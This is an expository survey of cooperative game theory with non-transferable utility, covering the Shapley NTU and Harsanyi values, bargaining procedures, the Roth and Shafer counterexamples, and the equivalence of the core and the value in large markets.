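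In a hyperplane game like this one, the average is the same for every ρ below 1. If the frontier is curved, the average approaches it only as ρ approaches 1, because the proposals then move closer together. The analysis covers equilibria in which players don't condition their behaviour on past rounds, since many other outcomes are possible if they do.

Hart and Mas-Colell also proved that any variation of their procedure within a certain class gives the consistent value in NTU games if it gives the Shapley value in TU games. This can fail outside that class. In *The Procedural Value*, de Clippel (2002) gave the active players a fixed number of rounds before a failed proposer has to leave. As that number grows, the outcome still approaches the Shapley value in TU games and the consistent value in hyperplane games, but in two-person bargaining it approaches a solution proposed by Howard Raiffa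 instead of Nash's. For the two traders, the utilities are then about (0.630, 0.608) instead of (0.667, 0.577), so trader 1 gets 63 percent of the goods rather than 67.

In Calvo's version, a randomly chosen player makes a final offer after a breakdown, and leaves with nothing if anyone refuses it. In the dispute over the estate, each creditor would have to offer the other 75 and keep 0, so both expect 37.5 from a breakdown. Bargaining from there leads to (50, 50), and the procedure always selects a single outcome. It also agrees with the consistent value in hyperplane games, so these versions give the same result in the coffee game.

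Ju and Vidal-Puga obtain the Shapley NTU value from a procedure that never excludes anyone. The players take turns in a random order. The first proposes a rule, which lists a payoff vector for every coalition. Each later player either joins an existing group and accepts its rule, or proposes a new rule to everyone who has already moved. A group adopts the new rule only if all its members agree. If everyone ends up under one rule, they get its payoffs for the grand coalition. If more than one rule remains, the process starts again with probability ρ, and with probability 1 − ρ each group gets the payoffs its rule lists for it. As ρ approaches 1, the expected payoffs approach a Shapley NTU value.

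The order 2, 1, 3 shows how this differs from Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure. Again let ρ = 0. Player 1 can propose a rule that gives the pair (0, 1) if player 3 stays out, but gives the three players (1, 0, 0) if player 3 joins. Player 2 can do no better by refusing. Player 3 can't persuade the pair to accept another proposal, because player 2 would want at least 1, which is the whole amount available. Player 3 may as well join, and player 1 gets everything. The consistent value gives player 1 only 1/2 in this order.

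Players 1 and 2 have weakened player 3 by threatening to give the whole pot to player 2, a plan that player 1 would dislike carrying out. In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, the pair would bargain again after player 3 left, and player 3 could count on them to settle for a total of less than 1. Whether (1/2, 1/2, 0) is plausible therefore depends on whether players 1 and 2 can bind themselves to the threat. *Forming coalitions and the Shapley NTU value* (Vidal-Puga, 2008) describes an earlier protocol that also leads to the Shapley NTU value, provided that the grand coalition can transfer weighted utility, as it can here.

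Salamanca describes the corresponding difference between two solutions for players with private information in terms of the "credibility" of threats. Myerson's extension of the Shapley NTU value requires equity only in the grand coalition. Salamanca's extension of the Harsanyi value requires it in every coalition's threat, but such a solution may not exist. One reason is that letting players throw utility away, which is harmless when no one has private information, can change their incentives to reveal what they know.

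Ju and Vidal-Puga list a non-cooperative foundation for the Harsanyi value as an open question, and there seems to be no established answer. In Harsanyi's original model, coalitions negotiate dividends, but those dividends are not derived from a game of offers and replies like the ones above. The coffee game suggests why such a foundation is hard to find. If player 3 left, the other two would have no obvious reason to choose (1/3, 1/3), a split that is equal at an exchange rate they could no longer use. They would instead bargain their way to their own Nash solution, (1/4, 1/2).

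### Weighted values and the core

Each of the three values selects a single point in the coffee game's core. Giving the players unequal bargaining weights produces a family of points, which might cover the core. In a TU game, a weighted Shapley value divides each dividend in proportion to fixed weights. Monderer, Samet and Shapley proved in 1992 that every core point of a TU game is a weighted Shapley value or a limit of such values. In the house sale, the payoffs approach the core point (6, 0, 0) as the owner's share of the total weight approaches 1.

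These weights represent asymmetries that the game leaves out, for instance that one player stands for a large department and another for a small one. They are different from the utility weights λ.

Yokote proved in *Essays on variants of the Shapley value* that the result carries over to NTU games under Kalai and Samet's weighted egalitarian solutions. In the coffee game, weights in the ratio 2 : 1 : 5 give the core point (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Players 1 and 2 first get (2/5, 1/5) from their pair. All three players then divide the remaining 2/5 in the same ratio, which adds 1/10, 1/20 and 1/4.

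The proof uses the fact that the payoffs move continuously along the frontier as the weights change. When the weights of some players shrink to 0, those players end up with no more than they can reach by themselves. With two players, the payoffs therefore cover every point of the core. With more than two players, Yokote raises the weights of those who get less than the target core point would give them, and uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some weights yield the target.

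In the coffee game, if the weights add up to 1, player 1 gets more than player 3 by an amount equal to player 1's weight. So the weighted egalitarian solutions and their limits make up exactly the core.

The Shapley NTU value doesn't have this property. Player 3 contributes nothing in the weighted game and so gets 0 whatever the bargaining weights are, which means the value can't select core points such as (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Yokote proves this with a similar three-player game. Weighted MC values, which average marginal contributions and then scale the result up or down until it reaches the frontier, also lack the property. In Yokote's example for those values, player 3 never receives a marginal contribution, although the core includes points where player 3 gets a positive payoff.

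Yokote proves that if V(N) is a half-space, every core point is a weighted average of the marginal contribution vectors from the different orders of arrival. The six orders in the coffee game produce only three different vectors, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2). These are the corners of the core, so the core consists of exactly their weighted averages.

Monderer, Samet and Shapley also proved that the core of a TU game equals the set of weighted Shapley values exactly when the game is convex, meaning that a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows. Yokote leaves open whether a similar result holds without transferable utility, where convexity has several different definitions.

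## Roth's game and Shafer's market: the dispute over the Shapley NTU value

All three values of the coffee game lie in its core, so no two players would both gain by breaking away from any of them. In March 1980, *Econometrica* published two counterexamples to the Shapley NTU value's membership in the core, a three-player game by Alvin Roth and a three-trader market by Wayne Shafer. In each, the value gives something to one player even though the other two would both gain by excluding that player. Critics and defenders of the value argued about the examples until 1986.

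### Roth's game

The game in Roth's *Values for Games without Sidepayments* (1980) has one parameter, a number p between 0 and 1/2. Players 1 and 2 can work together and get 1/2 each. Player 3 can work with either of them, but then player 3 gets 1 − p and the partner gets only p. Anyone left alone gets 0. With p = 0.1, for example, the possible outcomes are

(0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.1, 0, 0.9) and (0, 0.1, 0.9).

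The grand coalition can choose only one of these outcomes or a lottery over them, so the payoffs are expected utilities. Players can discard payoff but cannot transfer it to each other.

Neither player 1 nor player 2 can get more than 1/2. If the pair {1,2} forms with probability a and {1,3} with probability b, player 1 expects a/2 + bp, which is less than 1/2 unless a = 1. The same holds for player 2. So if a lottery gives player 3 any chance, players 1 and 2 both gain by leaving it and agreeing on 1/2 each. Player 3 can then offer either of them only p, which is less, so the core is the single point (1/2, 1/2, 0).

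Shapley's procedure gives a different result, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The payoffs add up to 1 in all three outcomes, so with equal utility weights every pair is worth 1, and so is the grand coalition. This is the TU majority game with M = 1, which has an empty core. Its players are interchangeable, so its Shapley value gives each of them 1/3. A lottery over the three outcomes achieves these payoffs in the original game. For p = 0.1, it picks the pair {1,2} with probability 17/27 and each of the other pairs with probability 5/27. So (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is a Shapley NTU value, and it is the only one, even if we allow weights of zero. Changing p changes the lottery's probabilities but not the players' payoffs.

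Roth's objection rests on very few assumptions. Players 1 and 2 both prefer (1/2, 1/2, 0) to every other feasible outcome, so they have no conflict of interest, and they can bring it about without anyone's help. Under the value, each would give up a third of that payoff for the benefit of a player who has nothing they need. Roth concluded that such results seem inconsistent with the hypothesis that the players are rational.

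The two answers differ because transfers would let player 3 break up the pair {1,2}. In the TU majority game, player 3 can do this by offering player 1 more than 1/2. In Roth's game with p = 0.1, even an equal split with player 1 would require moving 0.4 from player 3 to player 1, which the pair {1,3} cannot do. The grand coalition, however, can shift expected payoff one for one between player 3 and the others by changing the odds of the lottery. Shapley's procedure applies this exchange rate to pairs too, although they cannot use it.

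### The risk of holding out

Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, defended the value by arguing that players 1 and 2 take a risk if they hold out for each other. Suppose player 3 offers player 1 p. If player 1 accepts, p is certain. If player 1 refuses, player 3 may make player 2 the same offer, and if player 2 accepts, player 1 gets nothing.

Let q be the probability player 1 assigns to player 2 also holding out. Refusing then gives player 1 an expected payoff of q/2, which is better than the p from accepting only if q exceeds 2p. With p = 0.49, player 1 has to be more than 98 percent sure of player 2. By refusing, player 1 can gain only 0.01 and can lose 0.49, so a cautious player might well accept, and player 2 might expect that and accept first.

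The case p = 1/2 further supports the defence. All pairs are then alike, and the core consists of three points, as in the NTU majority game with M = 1. Before anyone knows which pair will form, the obvious estimate of each player's expected payoff is 1/3. If p drops to 0.499, the core shrinks to one point, where player 3 gets nothing. It is hard to believe that player 3's prospects fall from 1/3 to 0 because a partner's payoff has fallen by 0.001.

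With p = 0.1, however, player 1 needs only a little more than 20 percent confidence in player 2, and as p approaches 0 almost any confidence is enough. Player 3's claim under Aumann's argument therefore shrinks with p, so an argument about risk cannot explain why the Shapley NTU value is 1/3 for every p.

The exchange began well before it reached print. *Some further thoughts on the NTU value and related matters* (Roth, 1981) responded to Aumann more than three years before Aumann's comment appeared in *Econometrica*. The journal published a reply by Roth (1986) and a rejoinder by Aumann (1986) in the same issue, both under the title of the original comment, *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*.

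Roth's original argument suggests an answer to Aumann even when p is large. Player 1's only reason to accept p is the fear that player 2 might accept it, and the same is true of player 2 with respect to player 1. Cooperative theory assumes that players can talk and sign binding agreements, so players 1 and 2 could sign with each other at the start. But the theory also lets player 3 sign agreements, and the description of the game does not specify who talks to whom first.

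### Putting the game into moves

Harsanyi (1980), in *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"*, argued that cooperative solutions often run into such difficulties, which are best avoided by analyzing the game with a non-cooperative model of bargaining. Roth's game is a good test of that advice because it is small enough to solve under several sets of bargaining rules.

Suppose one of the three players, chosen at random, offers to pair with one of the others. If that player refuses, a proposer is again chosen at random, and so on until a pair agrees. The players don't mind waiting. If players 1 and 2 both turn player 3 down, they eventually get 1/2 each. This is an equilibrium for every p below 1/2, because neither would gain by pairing with player 3 for p instead.

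There can also be an equilibrium driven by fear, in which players 1 and 2 accept player 3's offer, though they still prefer each other when choosing a partner. Suppose player 1 refuses player 3. With probability 2/3, chance picks player 1 or player 2 in the next round, and player 1 gets 1/2. With probability 1/6, player 3 moves again and approaches player 1, who gets p. With probability 1/6, player 3 approaches player 2, who accepts, and player 1 gets 0. Player 1's expected payoff from refusing is therefore 1/3 + p/6. Accepting p is at least as good only if p ≥ 1/3 + p/6, which means p ≥ 2/5.

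Under these rules, fear can sustain itself when p is between 2/5 and 1/2, but not when p is smaller. Aumann's argument therefore has some merit, but only at the upper end of the range. Even there, player 3's expected payoff is (1 − p)/3, which is at most 1/5, and players 1 and 2 both prefer the other equilibrium.

Different rules can heavily favour player 3. In one version of Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, a player whose proposal fails has to leave at once. If nobody makes wasteful proposals, player 1 gets 0 when proposing, because players 2 and 3 insist on the p and 1 − p they could get without player 1, and those payoffs use up everything. Player 2 gets 0 when proposing for the same reason. When player 3 proposes, players 1 and 2 insist on 1/2 each. Player 3 therefore gets 1 − p two times out of three, for an expected payoff of 2(1 − p)/3. With p = 0.1 that is 0.6, while players 1 and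 2 expect only 0.2 each.

These payoffs are also the consistent value of the game. The Shapley NTU value seems to give player 3 too much, but the consistent value gives player 3 even more, because the procedure behind it can remove player 1 or player 2 and leave the other alone with player 3. That seems a strange feature for a game in which players 1 and 2 most want to be left alone together. Harsanyi's advice makes the assumptions visible, but it doesn't produce one answer. With p = 0.1, player 3 gets 0 under one procedure and 0.6 under the other.

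### Hart's calculation

Most of the debate concerned the Shapley NTU value. Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, pointed out that the older Harsanyi value had received much less attention, and computed it for both examples.

In Roth's game with equal weights, the Harsanyi value requires the members of every pair to receive equal payoffs that the pair can reach. Players 1 and 2 can have 1/2 each, so each gets a dividend of 1/2. Player 1 can get at most p with player 3, so player 3 has to give up anything above p to make their payoffs equal. Each of them gets a dividend of p, and the same goes for players 2 and 3.

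Before the grand coalition adds anything, players 1 and 2 have 1/2 + p each and player 3 has 2p. That makes 1 + 4p in total, but only 1 is available. The grand coalition's dividend must therefore be −4p/3 for each player, which gives

(1/2 − p/3, 1/2 − p/3, 2p/3).

With p = 0.1 this is (0.467, 0.467, 0.067). Player 3's payoff approaches 0 as p approaches 0, and all three payoffs approach 1/3 as p approaches 1/2.

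The table compares player 3's payoff under the different values with the confidence player 1 needs in order to hold out.

| p | Confidence player 1 needs | Shapley NTU value | Harsanyi value | Consistent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 percent | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.600 |
| 0.25 | 50 percent | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 0.40 | 80 percent | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.400 |
| 0.49 | 98 percent | 0.333 | 0.327 | 0.340 |

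According to Aumann's argument, player 3's claim grows as refusing player 3 becomes riskier. Of the three values, only the Harsanyi value moves in this direction. Aumann's argument is the best defence of the Shapley NTU value, but it supports the older Harsanyi value better.

Hart wrote that the difficulties "disappear" under the Harsanyi value and that the results largely agree with intuition. This is fair for small p, but Roth had criticized Harsanyi's solution along with Shapley's, and his argument from rational play does apply to both. For every p above 0, the Harsanyi value gives players 1 and 2 less than the 1/2 each they could get by ignoring player 3. With p = 0.4, they lose 0.133 each. Anyone who fully accepts Roth's argument must reject this outcome too, since the argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss. Hart's calculation answers a weaker complaint, that a sensible solution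 should at least reflect how little player 3 can offer.

### Shafer's market

The other example is more awkward for economists, because it is an ordinary exchange economy. A simplified version keeps the arithmetic short. Trader 1 owns one unit of good a, trader 2 owns one unit of good b, and trader 3 owns nothing. If a trader ends up with a units of the first good and b units of the second, the utilities are

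min(a, b) for traders 1 and 2, and (a + b)/2 for trader 3.

Traders 1 and 2 need the goods in equal amounts, like left and right shoes. Trader 3 can use either good without the other.

| Coalition | What its members can reach | Worth with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | any split of 1 | 1 |
| {1,3} | 0 for trader 1 and up to 1/2 for trader 3 | 1/2 |
| {2,3} | 0 for trader 2 and up to 1/2 for trader 3 | 1/2 |
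| All three | any split of 1 | 1 |

Each trader alone gets 0. Trader 3 adds nothing to the pair {1,2}, but adds 1/2 to trader 1 alone or to trader 2 alone. In a random order of arrival, trader 3 comes second, right after trader 1, with probability 1/6, and right after trader 2 with probability 1/6. Trader 3's Shapley value in the weighted game is therefore 1/6, and the other two share the remaining 5/6. Everyone can receive these amounts by consuming the two goods in equal quantities, so the Shapley NTU value is

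(5/12, 5/12, 1/6).

The Shapley NTU value gives a sixth of all the goods to a trader who brings nothing to the market, even though traders 1 and 2 could trade with each other and have 1/2 each.

The value of the house sale, (4, 1, 1), was also outside the core, so being outside the core is not what makes this result strange. That value paid a buyer who would not get the house, but this buyer had something to offer because the owner could have sold to either buyer. If Shafer's traders had money, trader 3 would be in a similar position. Trader 1, who has only one good, could sell it to trader 3 for up to 1/2, and that option would strengthen trader 1's position in negotiations with trader 2.

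Without money, trader 1 can give the good to trader 3 but gets nothing back. The worth of 1/2 for {1,3} is entirely trader 3's enjoyment of trader 1's property, yet the weighted game counts it as a gain that trader 3 brings to trader 1. If the pairs {1,3} and {2,3} had a worth of 0, trader 3 would get nothing instead of 1/6.

Treating trader 3 as a threat does not justify the payment. Trader 1 can tell trader 2, "give me more than half or I'll give my good away," and since the good is useless to trader 1 without trade, trader 1 would lose no more by giving it away than by keeping it. But trader 2 can make the same threat, so the two cancel out, and neither gives anyone a reason to pay trader 3.

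The Harsanyi value avoids the problem because it is built from what each pair can share equally. Trader 1 can only get 0 in the pair {1,3}, so trader 3 also gets 0 and the pair produces no dividend. Traders 1 and 2 get 1/2 each from their pair, and the grand coalition adds nothing. The result is (1/2, 1/2, 0), which is in the core. Hart's word "disappear" is accurate here, because this result meets even Roth's strict standard.

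### Shafer's own numbers

Shafer (1980), in *On the Existence and Interpretation of Value Allocation*, used smoother utility functions. Scafuri and Yannelis (1984), in *Non-Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations*, restate the example. Every trader has a utility of the form

((aᵏ + bᵏ)/2)^(1/k),

where a higher k means that the trader can more easily do without one of the goods. Traders 1 and 2 share the same k, and trader 3 has a higher one, at most 1. With k = 1 this is (a + b)/2, as in the simplified version. As k falls toward 0 it approaches √(ab), which leads to the same payoff sets as min(a, b), because in both cases one good alone is useless and a bundle with equal amounts of both gives that amount.

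Suppose that k = 1/2 for traders 1 and 2 and k = 1 for trader 3. One unit of a single good then gives trader 1 a utility of 1/4 and trader 3 a utility of 1/2. Trader 3's payoff is a third of the difference, which is 1/12, and traders 1 and 2 get 11/24 each. Trader 3's payoff comes entirely from getting more utility from a single good, and it would be 0 if trader 3 had the same tastes as the others.

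The original data have a second solution that the simplified version lacks. If trader 3 has a weight of 1/2 instead of 1, one unit of a single good counts for only 1/4 in trader 3's hands, the same as in trader 1's. Trader 3 then adds nothing to any coalition and receives nothing in the weighted game, so the Shapley NTU value is (1/2, 1/2, 0). Any smaller weight gives the same result. The sensible outcome is therefore also a Shapley NTU value for the original data, with positive weights for everyone, and a defender of the value could fairly say that the example shows too many solutions rather than a single absurd one.

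This resolution depends on a trader getting some use from a single good. In the version with min(a, b), trader 3 adds something to trader 1 at any positive weight, so (5/12, 5/12, 1/6) is the only value with positive weights. Allowing a weight of zero would restore (1/2, 1/2, 0) as a value, but Aumann rules out zero weights. In Roth's game, even a weight of zero doesn't help, because player 3 would still add p to player 1's payoff and so have a claim that the weight makes impossible to meet.

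### Identical traders with different payoffs

Shafer also objected that the value can treat identical traders differently. In his example, a fourth trader has the same preferences as trader 3 and, like trader 3, no initial endowment. If trader 4 has a weight of zero, trader 3 receives the same allocation as before and trader 4 receives nothing. Shafer left open whether this could happen when every trader has a positive weight.

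Scafuri and Yannelis showed that it can. In the numerical example, give traders 1, 2 and 3 a weight of 1 and trader 4 a weight of 1/2. Trader 4 adds nothing to any coalition, while trader 3 still adds 1/4 to trader 1 alone. The payoffs are

(11/24, 11/24, 1/12, 0).

Scafuri and Yannelis took this as evidence against reading the weights as comparisons of utility that emerge from the game. The objection is strong, because if a weight expresses how much a person's utility counts in a particular situation, two people in the same situation should have the same weight. Here one of them counts twice as much as the other only because the equations allow it.

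A partial answer is to require equal weights for identical traders. If everyone has a weight of 1, traders 3 and 4 share the 1/12 and get 1/24 each. But Aumann's axioms don't include this requirement. Scafuri and Yannelis note that no symmetry axiom could be added while the weights remain free. They also point out that competitive allocations always treat identical traders equally, as do the Shapley value of a TU game and the Nash solution. The Harsanyi value also does so in this example, giving both empty-handed traders 0.

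Allocating goods to a trader who starts with nothing can be reasonable. *The Value Allocation of an Economy with Differential Information* studies traders who know different things about the state of the world and whose trades can depend only on what they know. A trader with better information can enable trades that benefit everyone, and receives goods under the value allocation even with an initial endowment of zero. This trader contributes to the economy as a whole, whereas trader 3 in Shafer's market adds nothing once traders 1 and 2 are together.

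Another line of work drops the utility weights. *The Proportional Ordinal Shapley Solution for Pure Exchange Economies* (2022) extends Hart and Mas-Colell's potential to economies without money by measuring each trader's welfare against that trader's own endowment. Each trader must be indifferent between the final bundle and some multiple of the initial one, and that multiple is the trader's marginal contribution to the potential. Shafer's trader 3 starts with nothing, and so would have no claim to any goods under this approach. The drawback is that it measures people's gains by what they happen to own at the start.

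### What the dispute left open

The examples showed that the Shapley NTU value depends on the largest weighted sum a coalition can reach, but not on how its members can divide it. Salamanca (2018), in *A Comparison of NTU Values in a Cooperative Game with Incomplete Information*, confirms this in a game related to Roth's. Only player 1 knows whether the state is high (probability 4/5) or low. A player who works with player 3 gets a small share that depends on a parameter r between 0 and 1/2.

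If the players bargain before player 1 learns the state, the game is Roth's with all payoffs multiplied by 96 and p = 11r/12. The Shapley NTU value is (32, 32, 32) for every r. The Harsanyi value gives 176r/3 to player 3. When r = 0.1, this is about 5.9, and the other two players get about 45.1 each. If they bargain after player 1 learns the state, Myerson's extension of the Shapley NTU value still gives 32 to each of players 2 and 3, whatever r is. Salamanca's objection about threats that are not credible applies here too.

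Anyone who rejects (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in Roth's game has to give up one of Aumann's axioms. The obvious candidate is conditional additivity. As in the coffee game, it forces the value to be the same as if every pair could transfer payoff freely, although free transfers would greatly change what player 3 can offer. Roth's game is a good reason to doubt the axiom, even though it sounds harmless when stated abstractly.

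The dispute did not settle what a value is for. If it is the price a player would pay to take part, as Hart reads it, the question about Roth's game with p = 0.1 is whether a person would pay as much to be player 3 as to be player 1. Saying yes would require a peculiar theory of how the other two players behave. For p = 0.49 the answer is much less clear, and the core's payoff of 0 to player 3 looks like the more extreme claim.

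Hart declined to take sides in the 1990 survey, writing that the truth, if there is one, lies "somewhere in between". He suggested that the debate had probably helped bring about the axiomatic work on both values. For the extensions to private information, Salamanca likewise concludes that the two approaches bring out different features of a game and that theorists should keep both.

Both examples are also very small. Trader 3's allocation depends on the chance of meeting trader 1 before trader 2 arrives, but in a large market a random group nearly always contains traders of both kinds. Theorems by Champsaur, Mas-Colell and Cheng show that value allocations approach competitive ones as the number of traders grows, provided that identical traders get equal treatment. Scafuri and Yannelis left open whether the theorems hold without that condition.

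## A smooth market with money: core and value as a gradient

In a market with money and thousands of traders, the core and the Shapley value give the same payoffs if total worth changes smoothly with the number of traders. An example with two types of trader is enough to show why.

Each trader of the first type owns one unit of good a, and each trader of the second type owns one unit of good b. Everyone gets utility √(ab) + m from a units of the first good, b units of the second and m units of money. A coalition's profile is the pair (x, y), where x counts its members of the first type and y those of the second. Such a coalition owns x units of a and y units of b. If its x + y members share both goods equally, each gets √(xy)/(x + y) from the goods, so together they get √(xy). No other division gives more, because √(ab) is concave: the average of several people's utilities is never higher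 than the utility of their average bundle. The worth of the coalition is therefore

v(x, y) = √(xy).

Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (1999), in *The core of a class of non-atomic games*, prove the same for any market whose traders share a concave utility function that doubles when a bundle doubles. A coalition is then worth the utility one trader would get from all its goods.

### Homogeneity and concavity

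One trader of the first type and four of the second are worth √4 = 2, and doubling both numbers doubles the worth to √16 = 4. In general, v(tx, ty) = t·v(x, y) for every positive t, so v is positively homogeneous. Economists call this constant returns to scale, here with traders as the inputs. The worth is also superadditive, because two groups that merge can still trade separately. For example, the profiles (1, 4) and (4, 1) are worth 2 each, while the merged profile (5, 5) is worth 5.

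According to Hart (1994), in *Value Equivalence Theorems*, these are the essential properties of games that come from markets, and together they make v concave. Let z and w be two profiles and t a number between 0 and 1. Then

v(tz + (1 − t)w) ≥ v(tz) + v((1 − t)w) = t·v(z) + (1 − t)·v(w).

The inequality is superadditivity and the equality is homogeneity. The graph of v is a surface made of straight rays from the origin, and it bends only when the ratio of the two types changes.

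A function can be homogeneous without being superadditive. Aumann and Shapley (1970), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV*, mention √(x² + y²), which doubles when x and y both double. One unit of each type would be worth about 1.41 together and a total of 2 apart, so the two types would have no reason to cooperate.

### Euler's theorem

The gradient of v is the vector of its partial derivatives, which are the marginal products of the two types. For √(xy) it is

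( ½√(y/x), ½√(x/y) ).

At (1, 4) the marginal products are (1, 1/4). If every trader is paid the marginal product of their type, the total is 1·1 + 4·(1/4) = 2, which equals v(1, 4).

Leonhard Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions guarantees this. Differentiate both sides of v(tx, ty) = t·v(x, y) with respect to t, then set t = 1. The left side becomes x times the first partial derivative plus y times the second, and the right side becomes v(x, y). So

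x·∂v/∂x + y·∂v/∂y = v(x, y)

wherever v is differentiable. The same argument works for any number of types.

Differentiating with respect to x instead gives t·∂v/∂x(tx, ty) = t·∂v/∂x(x, y). The t cancels, so the marginal products are the same at (tx, ty) as at (x, y) and depend on the ratio of the types, not on the size of the market. The first fact makes the gradient a possible way to divide the worth, and the second explains why the Shapley value gives the same division.

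### The core as a set of slopes

Now suppose the market has 100,000 traders of the first type and 400,000 of the second. In units of 100,000, its profile is (1, 4), and a coalition can have practically any profile up to that. Theorists often replace such a population with a continuum, in which no single player has any weight. They call the result a non-atomic game.

In the core of such a market, all traders of the same type get the same payoff. If they didn't, the worse-paid half of each type would together receive less than half the total. But these traders form a half-size copy of the market, which is worth half the total by homogeneity, so they would do better on their own.

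A core payoff is therefore a pair (p₁, p₂), one amount for each type, that satisfies

p₁ + 4p₂ = v(1, 4) and p₁x + p₂y ≥ v(x, y) for every coalition (x, y).

Any profile larger than the market can be scaled down until it fits, so by homogeneity the inequality holds for it too. The plane p₁x + p₂y therefore lies on or above the surface v everywhere and touches it at (1, 4), which makes (p₁, p₂) a supporting slope of v at that point. The difference p₁x + p₂y − v(x, y) is never negative and equals 0 at (1, 4), so it has a minimum there. If v is smooth, both partial derivatives of the difference must be 0 at that point, so p₁ must equal ∂v/∂x = 1 and p₂ must equal ∂v/∂y = 1/4.

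These payoffs are in the core because the condition x + y/4 ≥ √(xy) is the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, applied to x and y/4. No other division is in the core. For example, the payoffs (1.2, 0.2) also add up to 2, but a coalition of 60,000 traders of the first type and 360,000 of the second would receive 1.44 under them and could produce √(0.6 × 3.6) ≈ 1.47.

Einy and colleagues prove in general that the core consists of the supporting slopes that divide the total exactly. A smooth worth function has only one such slope, but a worth function with a kink can have many, as in the glove market below.

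A single slope also makes it easy to see how payoffs respond to the population. If the second type grows from 4 to 9 units, the core payoffs move from (1, 0.25) to (1.5, 0.167), so the type that became more common gets less. *Large Games and Economies with Effective Small Groups* describes this as a general law. In games where small groups can realize all the gains from cooperation, changes in population and changes in core payoffs point in opposite directions.

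### Why the Shapley value approaches the gradient

With one trader of the first type and four of the second, the Shapley value is easy to compute. When the first-type trader arrives, the number of others already in the room is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so this trader collects

(0 + 1 + √2 + √3 + 2)/5 ≈ 1.229

on average. The other four share the remaining 0.771, or about 0.193 each. These payoffs are some way from (1, 0.25), because a random group drawn from five people rarely has the same mix as the whole.

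In a large market, a random sample of traders nearly always has about the same mix of types as the whole. A random half of a market with 100 traders of the first type and 400 of the second will contain about 50 of the first type, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, or 9 percent. With 10,000 and 40,000 traders, the standard deviation falls to about 0.9 percent. A trader who arrives at a random moment therefore almost certainly finds a scaled-down copy of the whole market. Marginal products are the same at every scale, so a first-type trader adds about 1 whether a tenth or nine tenths of the traders have already arrived. The trader's average contribution over random arrival times is therefore also about 1.

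Aumann and Shapley's diagonal formula makes this precise. For a market with profile (X, Y), the payoff to each trader of the first type is

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ ∂v/∂x (tX, tY) dt,

and the formula for the second type uses ∂v/∂y. The variable t is the fraction of the market that has already arrived, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The name comes from the straight line of proportional samples along which the formula evaluates the derivative. In the words of *Values and Derivatives*, a player's value is the marginal contribution to a "perfect sample" of the population, averaged over all sample sizes. If v is homogeneous, the integrand is constant and the integral is simply the gradient at (X, Y).

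*Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (Neyman, 2001) states the corresponding result for finite games. If v is continuously differentiable and every player is small enough, the formula approximates each player's Shapley value with an error that is small even relative to that player's size. The function √(xy) does not quite meet the differentiability condition, because its derivatives grow without bound as one type's share approaches zero. Aumann and Shapley covered such cases with a separate condition for continuous, non-decreasing functions. In a large market, samples with almost none of one type are too rare to affect the average.

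The core narrows to the same point, but at a different speed. The table shows markets with one, two and four copies of the original five traders, where traders of the same type receive equal pay.

| Traders of each type | Core payoffs, first type | Core payoffs, second type | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.928 to 2 | 0 to 0.268 | (1.229, 0.193) |
| 2 and 8 | 0.967 to 1.056 | 0.236 to 0.258 | (1.159, 0.210) |
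| 4 and 16 | 0.984 to 1.020 | 0.245 to 0.254 | (1.101, 0.225) |
| limit | 1 | 0.25 | (1, 0.25) |

The value is inside the core in the first row but outside it in the next two, because the core shrinks faster than the value converges. In the market with ten traders, one trader of the first type and five of the second together receive 2.210 under the value but could produce √5 ≈ 2.236 by themselves, a gain of only about 0.004 each. With twenty traders, no coalition can gain more than about 0.002 per member.

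*Large Games: Fair and Stable Outcomes* (1987) proves that, for a broad class of large finite games, the Shapley value lies in the ε-core, where coalitions can gain at most a small amount ε, and that ε approaches 0 as the game grows. Real markets are finite, so we should expect the value to be only approximately stable in them.

Aumann and Shapley proved that, for a continuum of players, the core of any superadditive, homogeneous game in their class of suitably smooth games has exactly one member, the value. To show that the value is in the core, they add a small copy of a coalition to the whole market. For example, a coalition with profile (1, 1) is worth 1. If a copy one hundredth its size is added, superadditivity and homogeneity imply that the market's worth rises by at least 0.01. It actually rises from 2 to √(1.01 × 4.01) ≈ 2.0125. As the copy shrinks, the increase per unit of size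 approaches 1 + 1/4, which is the coalition's payoff under the gradient. For every coalition, this limit is at least the coalition's own worth, so no coalition can do better alone.

### A shorter proof by the potential

Hart also derives the result from the potential, a function defined so that each player's payoff in a finite game is the amount by which the potential falls when that player leaves. In the market with five traders, the potential is 1.229. It falls to 0 without the first-type trader and to 1.037 without one of the others, which again gives payoffs of 1.229 and 0.193.

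In a large market, the drop caused by one trader's departure becomes a partial derivative. The potential P must therefore satisfy P(0, 0) = 0 and

x·∂P/∂x + y·∂P/∂y = v(x, y),

so that the payments use up the worth of every profile. Only one function does this, and its gradient is the value. But Euler's theorem says that v itself satisfies the equation when v is homogeneous. So P = v, and the value is the gradient of v.

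The diagonal formula follows from the same equation. Along the line of profiles (tx, ty), the potential grows at the rate v(tx, ty)/t, so P(x, y) is the integral of v(tx, ty)/t from t = 0 to t = 1. Differentiating with respect to x cancels the division by t and leaves the integral of ∂v/∂x(tx, ty), which is the diagonal formula. The derivation also works for worth functions that aren't homogeneous, as long as the integrals exist. In that case P differs from v, and the value is an average of marginal products that change with scale.

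### Smoothness without homogeneity

Smoothness alone does not make the core and the value agree. The following examples use three smooth worth functions for a large population with one unit of each type.

| Worth function | Gradient at (1, 1) | Sum of marginal products | Core | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(xy) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (xy)^(1/3) | (1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 | empty | (1/2, 1/2) |
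| xy | (1, 1) | 2 | many payoffs, including (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |

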